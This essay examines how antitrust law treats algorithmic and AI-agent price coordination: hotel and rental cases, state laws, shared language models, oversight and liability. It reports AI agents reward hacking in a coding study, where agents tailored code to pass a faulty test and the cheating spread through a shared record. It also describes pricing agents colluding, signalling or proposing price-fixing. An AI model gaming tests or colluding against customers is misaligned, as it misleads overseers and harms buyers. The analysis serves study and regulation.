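The Atlantic City guests also alleged that the hotels' prices had risen together while occupancy fell. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more per room, so their room revenue rose by about 19% (0.95 × 1.25 ≈ 1.19).

Parallel prices aren't enough under *Twombly*, so the Third Circuit looked for plus factors. The hotels had a motive to conspire, because they had struggled financially for years after the 2008 recession. They also seemed to act against their own interests. Atlantic City's casino hotels had traditionally kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers, and in 2019 gambling still brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue and rooms about 19%. A hotel with empty rooms therefore had a strong reason to undercut its rivals.

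The judges acknowledged that these two factors may show only that a market has few sellers who watch each other. But they thought the gambling revenue made the hotels' behaviour more suspicious than usual, and they found signs of a common plan. According to the guests, every hotel knew that its recommendations were based on confidential data from all of them, and that the others knew this too. A Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price. Cendyn had also led discussions with industry managers, including some from these hotels, about how to avoid price wars.

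The hotels replied that they had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018. The court considered this largely irrelevant, because the guests' case was about how the hotels used the software once they all had it. The hotels also pointed out that they could reject any recommendation. But competitors can agree on prices without always keeping to them, and a hotel that follows 90% of recommendations rarely rejects one.

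The court's inference from the empty rooms is open to question. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" for the hotels' confidence that they wouldn't be undercut. But a hotel that used to rent 100 rooms at $100 and now rents 95 at $125 takes in $1,875 more for its rooms, so it is worse off only if each of the five missing guests would have brought in more than $375 of other profit, mostly from gambling. Software that merely detected that guests would pay more could have produced the same figures. This doesn't rule out a conspiracy, since an individual hotel might have earned even more by undercutting the rest. One of the accused hotels, the Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, didn't fit the pattern, since its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

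### How far the rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about whether the two courts contradict each other. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes the cases as nearly identical and says the second ruling creates a split. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the rulings "largely reconcilable". In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) give reasons on both sides and think the Supreme Court might eventually take up the issue.

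On the law, Arnold & Porter's reading is more persuasive, because the courts answered different questions. The Ninth Circuit decided whether separate licences restrain competition when the hotels have no agreement with each other, while the Third Circuit decided whether guests had alleged enough to suggest that the hotels had one. Bea accepted that hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations, even non-binding ones. The Third Circuit didn't discuss his reasoning and mentioned the Las Vegas case only in describing how the trial judge had reached the decision it was reversing.

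The courts interpreted similar conduct differently. Bea suggested that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusted them or found them convenient, whereas the Third Circuit thought that a 90% acceptance rate supported an inference of agreement. Bea also saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel's decision to maximise profit rather than occupancy, which economists assume firms do. The Third Circuit treated a similar change as a suspicious break with past practice. These differences could affect the result in a case whose facts fall between these two.

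Neither court found that a conspiracy had taken place. Both were deciding whether a case could go ahead, and at that stage judges assume the alleged facts are true. The Third Circuit stressed that it had reached no conclusions about how the software works. The Atlantic City guests can now seek evidence on whether Rainmaker combines the hotels' data. If it doesn't, they will lose the main fact that distinguishes their case from the one in Las Vegas.

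### Coordination "without ever communicating"

The Third Circuit also claimed more broadly that AI software can help competitors coordinate prices and share information "without ever communicating with each other". This makes sense only if communicating means contacting a rival directly, since it would otherwise be odd to say that competitors share information without communicating.

A hotel can learn about a rival from the software's price recommendations without seeing the rival's bookings. Suppose the rival is full on half of all nights, and the software recommends a high price to the first hotel on 90% of those nights and 10% of the others. A high recommendation then carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the rival is full, the same amount as the two lanterns did when the sexton was right nine times out of ten.

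Whether the rival is signalling depends on which account of communication is applied. On the selection account, its data are merely a cue if it supplies them just to get good recommendations. They come closer to a signal if it keeps supplying them because this leads other hotels to charge more. On Grice's account, the rival would have to intend the first hotel to recognise what it meant to convey, which is unlikely when the software blends everyone's data into a single number. EU competition law is less demanding, since it covers indirect contact that reveals a firm's plans.

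The guests also allege some communication of a more familiar kind. They say Cendyn told the hotels that, if they all adopted the software, it would use data from all of them to generate significantly higher prices for each. If so, Cendyn put the same plan to every hotel, much as the cinema chain did in *Interstate Circuit*, and a hotel could respond by using the software. The court could therefore have let the case proceed without suggesting that competitors can collude with no communication.

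The judges seem to have cared more about what the hotels knew than about whether they had been in contact. Judge L. Felipe Restrepo said at the hearing that the hotels had shared sensitive information and "knew their competitors were doing the same thing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Signal Openness to AI Collusion Claims Against Hotels* (2025). Two petrol stations also know a lot about each other's behaviour, but they don't hand over private records. A hotel that lets its rivals benefit from its confidential data gives up an advantage, which suggests that it expects something in return.

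However, it might expect only a better forecast. The Third Circuit cited research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts can make collusion harder. When sellers can predict that customers will soon be willing to pay high prices, each has more to gain by undercutting the others.

### RealPage and the rental market

The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which supplies software for setting rents, ended in a settlement. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords had each agreed with RealPage to share confidential data and to use software designed to align their rents, and these agreements together harmed tenants. The department's theory resembles the one that failed in Las Vegas, except that here the department alleged that the software used landlords' confidential data to advise their competitors.

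The two sides proposed the settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and, according to Fortune (2025), paid the department no damages. The terms in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) include the following:

- When the software recommends a rent, it can't use confidential data from other owners' properties, apart from narrow exceptions.
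- RealPage can train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old and don't come from current leases.
- RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them.
- Any limit on how fast recommended rents can change must be the same in both directions. A program that could raise a rent by 3% a day but lower it by only 1% would tend to push rents up.

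Another term of the settlement applies even when the software uses no confidential data. If a building has too little history of its own, RealPage may use a "synthetic curve", an artificial estimate of supply or demand. It cannot use the same curve for competing owners in the same urban area, because the Department of Justice regards a shared curve as a way to align prices. Suppose a curve exaggerates how much tenants will pay. If only one landlord uses it, that landlord will lose tenants to cheaper buildings and may notice the mistake. If competing landlords all use it, tenants will have fewer cheaper buildings to move to, so the mistake may last longer.

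These terms bind RealPage, but they don't establish what the Sherman Act requires of anyone else. The settlement also left other cases open, and WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina was continuing its own.

### Laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on shared pricing software. California's law, Assembly Bill 325, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method used by two or more people that "uses competitor data" to influence prices or other commercial terms. The data need not be confidential. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm only when this is part of a conspiracy or when someone coerces another person into adopting its recommendations. It also makes conspiracy claims under state law easier to bring, because plaintiffs have to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but not facts that tend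 to exclude independent action.

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rented housing. It prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information such as rents from two or more landlords, analysing it and recommending terms. A landlord breaks the law only by acting knowingly or recklessly, but the ban doesn't separately require proof that landlords agreed with each other. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates freedom of speech.

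### When the shared program is a general language model

Suppose two hotels on the same street each use an agent to set room prices, and both agents are built on the same general language model. Each agent sees its own hotel's records and the prices anyone can find online. The developer doesn't combine the hotels' data, and neither hotel knows which model the other uses.

This is probably lawful under both appeal rulings. The hotels bought the same service independently, as in Las Vegas, without the data exchange at the centre of the Atlantic City case. The Third Circuit agreed that courts should be careful not to criminalise an industry's use of the same software, and it distinguished the alleged scheme from competitors using identical spreadsheets. If the hotels were landlords, New York's law probably wouldn't apply either, because the model doesn't collect information from both. California's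 definition might cover the model, since the agents use competitors' prices, but a plaintiff would still have to show conspiracy or coercion.

Unlike a spreadsheet or a market research report, though, a language model can make the decision itself. In Bea's example, the hotels learn the same facts but decide separately how to respond. Here, copies of one model decide for both hotels, and copies of a model often make the same choice.

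An agent that knew this might take it into account. In the earlier example of two sellers, each earns 15 if both hold a high price and 10 if both compete, and a seller that undercuts while the other holds earns 22. Suppose the seller that gets undercut earns 2. If the agents have a probability q of making the same choice, then, as each agent sees it:

- holding the high price earns 15q + 2(1 − q) on average;
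- charging a low price earns 10q + 22(1 − q) on average.

Holding is at least as good when 13q + 2 ≥ 22 − 12q, which means q ≥ 0.8. Two agents that were confident enough that they think alike could therefore choose the high price in a single period, with no messages, pooled data or threat of punishment. Many decision theorists would reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. The experiments by Fish and colleagues don't show that pricing agents reason this way, since nobody told the agents that their rival was a program.

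Even if the agents did reason this way, the hotels would have no rim, because neither has promised the other anything and neither knows that they share a model. But they could create a rim by agreeing to use the same model. Suppose one owner tells another, "We'll leave our prices to this model if you will", and the other signs up the next day. The owners have then agreed on how to set their prices without discussing any price. The Department of Justice has proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a company that manages rental housing, to prevent this kind of arrangement. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar Willow Bridge from agreeing with other owners or managers, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product.

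The Willow Bridge proposal also shows how hard it is to classify a general-purpose model. The proposal defines a pricing product as any software or service that generates or recommends rents, except "general purpose spreadsheet software". A language model that recommends rents seems to fit the definition, and the exception doesn't mention language models. The proposal would also stop Willow Bridge from using another company's pricing product if the product contains a model trained on other landlords' confidential data, but a landlord can't easily tell what data a general-purpose model was trained on.

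If the developer trained its next model on the two hotels' conversations, one hotel's confidential prices could influence the advice the other received without either hotel noticing. This would pool their data to some extent. But the Third Circuit relied on the allegation that each hotel knew about the pooling and knew that its competitors did too, which would not be true of hotels unaware of the training. Sethi's test, which checks whether users' prices rise as more competitors adopt a program, might still detect an effect, but investigators would first have to find out which hotels used the model.

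## What the classification changes for oversight and liability

A company that runs many agents, or a regulator that watches a market full of them, has to decide what to monitor. Agents can coordinate through prices, shared files and other ordinary actions as well as messages, so reading their messages isn't enough. A supervisor also has to watch results and sometimes run tests. The classification also affects who pays when customers lose money, because only some laws require an agreement.

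### What a supervisor would find

The table shows what three methods of supervision could reveal about the two sellers.

| | Reading messages | Watching prices | Testing copies of the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A: the agents see only prices and profits | Nothing | High prices, if the supervisor knows what competitive prices would be | Whether each agent punishes price cuts |
| Scene B: one agent makes brief price moves at night | Nothing | A night-time move before each joint increase | Whether the rival responds to the move, and why the leader makes it |
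| Scene C: the agents email each other | The offer and any reply | Whether prices rose afterwards | Whether the emails caused the rise |
| Scene D: both sellers use one supplier's program | Nothing between the sellers, but perhaps the supplier's promises to each | Whether users' prices rise as more sellers adopt the program | Whether one seller's data affect the other's recommended price |

Messages are the easiest evidence to interpret. An email offering to fix a price reveals a proposal that price data would miss if prices never moved. A supervisor can also read the notes that language-model agents write to themselves, such as those about avoiding price wars in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

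A supervisor can detect harm by watching prices, whatever the cause, but needs a competitive price to compare them with. Researchers who simulate a market can calculate that price because they wrote the formula for demand, but the supervisor of a real market has to estimate it. The law firm Bristows advises businesses to monitor their agents and intervene quickly if the agents risk coordinating prices or exchanging sensitive information with competitors.

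### Cheating that spread through a shared record

Bad behaviour can spread between agents that have agreed on nothing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that wrote computer programs and looked for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each problem came with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

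Working alone, agents cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The first agent to cheat probably wasn't communicating with its teammates. It wrote its code to pass the test, and other software copied the code into the record. On the selection account, the code was a cue, because the agent would have had the same reason to write it even if nobody else could see it. Researchers who treat any strong causal influence as communication would have to count the code as a message.

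Imitation explains part of the result, since the cheat gave teammates a working method to copy, but the acceptance label mattered too. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when they were told in an added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests that agents treated the label as permission. If so, the label is the part of the record most like a message, although it was meant to show only that the code had passed the tests.

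An investigator who looked for an agreement would find no proposal, acceptance or commitment. The cheating isn't tacit coordination either, because an agent that cheats on its own test gains nothing from a teammate's cheating, whereas a seller that keeps its price high benefits when its rival does the same.

Searching the agents' messages for encouragement wouldn't have helped much either. In an experiment with a team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater posted a message endorsing its approach, and 54 of 84 cheated when it posted nothing. But when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, the number fell to 18, so supervisors have good reason to read messages for warnings as well as plots. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

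In another experiment, warnings worked much less well when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. With that label, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. This checks outcomes, but with a different measure from the one the agents are trying to satisfy. The cheaters did very well on the visible tests. Similarly, a seller in Scene A that looked only at its own profits would conclude that its agent was doing its job well.

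The study is evidence that cheating can spread without an agreement, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents working on another cheated.

### Treating every influence as a conspiracy

Agents can coordinate without messages, but a supervisor would also be mistaken to suspect all agents that respond to each other. In Vaid's networks, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% if the honest agents posted warnings. A rule that stopped agents from influencing each other would have blocked the warnings along with the cheats. In a market, such a rule could stop one shop from matching another's discount.

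The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has urged US agencies to clarify that liability for algorithmic pricing requires evidence of coordination, not just parallel use of software. That requirement is sensible for punishing someone but would be too strict for opening an investigation, because in Scenes A and B the evidence may not exist until someone tests the programs.

Even a correct classification may not suggest a remedy. MLex (2026) reports that at a conference in March 2026, the law professor Eric Posner raised the same difficulty as Turner about ordering firms to ignore their rivals' prices. He wanted to see how firms use pricing algorithms before deciding what to do.

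One solution is to match the response to the evidence. Unusually high prices could justify testing the agents. A test that showed one agent responding to another's night-time price moves could justify an order to change the software. Neither the prices nor the test result would be enough to call the sellers conspirators.

### Attributing acts and knowledge to a deployer

If an agent causes harm, the legally responsible party might be whoever deployed it, the developer of the underlying model, or the vendor that turned the model into a pricing product. Possibly nobody is legally responsible.

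The usual starting point is agency law, which covers people ("agents"), such as employees, who act on behalf of others ("principals"). A company is generally responsible for what its employees do as part of their jobs, even if they disobey instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an employee who bought supplies for a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. Managers had told the employee not to do this, but an appeal court upheld the company's conviction under the Sherman Act.

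Agency law also attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal. If a hotel's sales manager finds out what a rival will charge next month, the hotel normally counts as knowing it too.

Programs fit the rule about acts much better than the rule about knowledge. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. So if a seller's software emails an offer, it is easy to treat the offer as the seller's own, as UNCITRAL's model law does for contracts. But an instrument doesn't know anything. A thermometer in a locked room may read 40 degrees without its owner knowing that the room is hot.

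A court could decide to count only what people at the firm knew. In Scene B, a seller whose staff never looked at its night-time prices would then count as knowing nothing about the signal, which would give firms a reason not to look. US courts treat people as knowing something if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out, but this rule doesn't apply to staff who never suspected anything.

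Another possibility is to treat whatever the program has stored as the firm's knowledge. This is reasonable if a language-model agent has written "my competitor raises its price whenever I do this" in notes that staff could have read. It is much less reasonable for a Q-learning agent, whose knowledge, if it has any, consists of thousands of profit estimates that would mean little to most employees.

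A court could also ask what the firm *should* have discovered. This test is easier to apply, but it assesses carelessness rather than conspiracy, because someone who fails to notice a plan hasn't joined it.

Attribution can't create an agreement, either. In Scene A, it only gives us two sellers that charged high prices.

EU competition law distinguishes employees from outside contractors. A firm is responsible for an employee's conduct even if its managers knew nothing about it. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a case about an adviser who had worked on competing bids for the same contract, the Court of Justice held that a firm is responsible for an independent contractor's conduct only if:

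- the contractor was in fact working under the firm's direction or control;
- the firm knew of the anticompetitive plan and meant to contribute to it; or
- the firm could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

The court's decision is a useful comparison, though it wasn't about software. A seller that writes its agent's instructions and can switch it off seems to have the necessary control, so the agent's "Yes" in Scene C would probably count against the seller. A seller that receives recommendations from a supplier's program, as in Scene D, has much less control over how the program works.

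### When a supplier is responsible

A firm can break EU cartel law without selling anything in the market concerned. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped organise cartel meetings among makers of plastic additives. A vendor in Scene D might be in a similar position if it knowingly helped sellers coordinate. A developer that supplied a general language model without knowing anything about the sellers or their market would be harder to blame.

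According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, regulators have emphasised that the business that deploys a tool, rather than the technology provider, is responsible for complying with competition law. But providers can still be investigated. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began to investigate whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* points out that CoStar is also under investigation.

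### Liability without an agreement

Three other kinds of liability avoid the question of whether the sellers agreed.

**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. For example, suppose a seller could spend $20,000 on tests that would reliably show whether its pricing agent will collude. Without the tests, there is a 5% chance that the agent will overcharge customers by $1 million. The expected harm is

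0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000,

so it would be careless not to run the tests. Nobody has to decide whether the agent communicated or intended anything.

Courts in the US and England generally don't allow people to sue over carelessness that has cost them only money, unless they had a special relationship with the person at fault, such as a client has with an accountant. Customers who overpaid for a hotel room have usually lost only money. They would also have to show that the seller owed them a duty to prevent high prices, which sellers ordinarily don't.

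**Product liability** makes a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defective product. An EU directive that applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 counts software as a product, so a developer could be responsible for a defective AI system. However, the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not overcharges. A seller fined because of its agent might try to recover the money from the vendor, but whether it could would depend mostly on their contract.

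Strict liability applies even to people who took every reasonable precaution. Someone who keeps a tiger may have to pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. A legislature could similarly make sellers refund any overcharge that results from their agents' coordination.

Strict liability would avoid the question of whether sellers agreed, but it would make the question of harm more important because the rule would have to define an overcharge. In the simulated market that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used, sellers charged about 1.78 on average, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47, so a refund would be about 0.31 per sale. In a real market, experts would disagree about the competitive price. Sellers might also give up useful software to avoid the risk of liability.

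### Criminal and civil consequences

Most price-fixing cases in the US can be criminal, civil or both. A convicted individual can spend up to ten years in prison. In *United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act requires intent, though it can be enough that defendants knew the likely effects of their actions. A civil plaintiff can win without proving that intent, but under section 1 still has to prove an agreement.

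If nobody at either seller in Scene C knew about the emails, a prosecutor would have no person to charge and would struggle to convict the companies, because a company's criminal intent normally comes from its employees. Customers might still win a civil case if a court judged the emails by how a reasonable seller would have understood them.

In a civil case, a lot of money can depend on whether there was a conspiracy. Suppose one of two sellers overcharged its customers by $600,000 and the other by $400,000. If they conspired, the customers can claim three times the total overcharge, or $3 million, and can collect all of it from either seller. If the sellers only matched each other's prices, the customers get nothing under section 1.

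Fines in Europe usually fall on companies. In the UK they can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, and companies may also have to pay damages. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules through negligence, without proving intent, but there still has to be an agreement or a concerted practice.

A seller that finds a suspicious email from its own agent has a reason to act quickly, because in the US only the first cartel member to report the cartel can qualify for leniency from prosecutors. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department advised companies to apply for a place in the queue before finishing their investigations. He also told them to know what data their pricing tools use and where the results go.

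### Who could answer for the four scenes

In Scene A, probably nobody is liable under current cartel law. That could be different if a vendor had promised each seller that its program would keep prices high once the other seller adopted it.

In Scene B, the signals may be real without anyone being legally responsible for them, at least until a seller's staff notice them and let them continue.

In Scene C, the sellers are the obvious defendants because the agents wrote on their behalf. The developer is more exposed to liability than it may seem, because Li and colleagues found that some models proposed price-fixing more often than others, and a developer might know that its model has this tendency. But a developer doesn't join a cartel just by knowing that some users' agents may propose one.

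In **Scene D**, the vendor may be the easiest to sue, since it designed the program and has a contract with each seller. If the sellers also agreed with each other to follow the program, all three could be liable for the same conspiracy. If they didn't, a US plaintiff would have to show that the separate contracts themselves restrained competition, which the Las Vegas hotel guests failed to do.

### Official positions

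Few authorities have said how these rules apply to AI agents. According to Goodwin's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination For The Digital Age* (2025), as of December 2025 no case had tested decisions made by such agents.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reported in *Avis n° 26-A-05* (July 2026) that one online retailer had told it learning agents might coordinate prices tacitly, "même sans intention collusive" (even without any intention to collude). The authority thought tacit coordination could arise if sellers used only a few different agents. It also cited the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) for the possibility that advanced systems told to maximise profit could learn to coordinate without any firm intending it.

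The authority nevertheless concluded that AI agents' role was still too limited for them to operate cartels, because they couldn't yet negotiate or truly represent a buyer on their own. This describes online shopping in France, where people couldn't yet buy through an agent, better than it describes what agents can do. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents had already negotiated on people's behalf. The sellers' agents in Scene A also don't need to negotiate with anyone to keep prices high.

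The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, recommended that governments make full use of existing law and try guidelines before writing new rules. Its opinion doesn't decide whether any particular conduct is illegal, and the authority says in *AI agents*, an English summary, that it remains free to bring cases later.

The US has had no federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the ones from 2000. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on what a replacement should cover and gave algorithmic pricing as one example. They were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines would explain how the agencies intend to apply the law, but wouldn't bind the courts.

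Officials' comments at the March conference suggest which cases guidelines could make clearer. Daniel Graulich, who advises an FTC commissioner, said that a tool is probably low-risk if it gives a company individual advice that isn't really based on its competitors. He was more concerned about tools that combine insights from competing companies. This distinction helps with Scene D, but not with Scene A, where each seller has its own program.

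Adam Cella, a lawyer for a congressional subcommittee, described separate algorithms that "learn to collude and talk to each other" as a difficult case for the law on agreements. MLex reports that he also thought companies' self-interest would ensure that they knew when their tools were colluding. This seems optimistic, because a company that wants to know may still see only rising profits.

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it. The law doesn't make any new conduct illegal. So a seller in Scene C couldn't escape liability by saying that its agent accepted the offer on its own. A seller in Scene A wouldn't need that defense, because customers would still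 have to prove that there was an agreement.

### One definition or several?

A single definition of agreement would make the law more predictable. A firm could design its software to meet one standard, and researchers could test for the same thing courts look for. Elizabeth Odette, who chairs a task force of state antitrust enforcers in the US, complained at the March conference that some draft laws might not define AI or algorithmic pricing properly. She said it is very difficult for enforcers to work out what counts as a violation if nobody has defined it.

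Using the same term in different senses also causes confusion. Li and colleagues use "tacit collusion" for emails that hint at coordination. Someone who read only that they had found tacit collusion could conclude that an agent had kept prices high without communicating, when it had sent an email, perhaps with no effect.

The case for using several definitions is that mistakes do more harm in some settings than in others. An engineer may waste an afternoon if monitoring software wrongly flags two agents, but someone may go to prison if a jury makes the same mistake. It is therefore reasonable to use a broad definition when deciding what to check and a narrow one when deciding whom to punish. The law already does something similar when it treats the undercover officer's "yes" differently in contract and conspiracy cases.

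People may wrongly carry a conclusion from one setting to another. If an engineer reports "collusion detected" because two prices moved together, a plaintiff may present the report as evidence that the sellers conspired. Engineers could reduce this risk by recording what happened before classifying it. They might write, for instance, that one agent emailed an offer at noon, the other read it at ten past, and both prices rose the next morning. A supervisor, a civil court and a jury could all use that record, even if they disagreed about how to classify the events.
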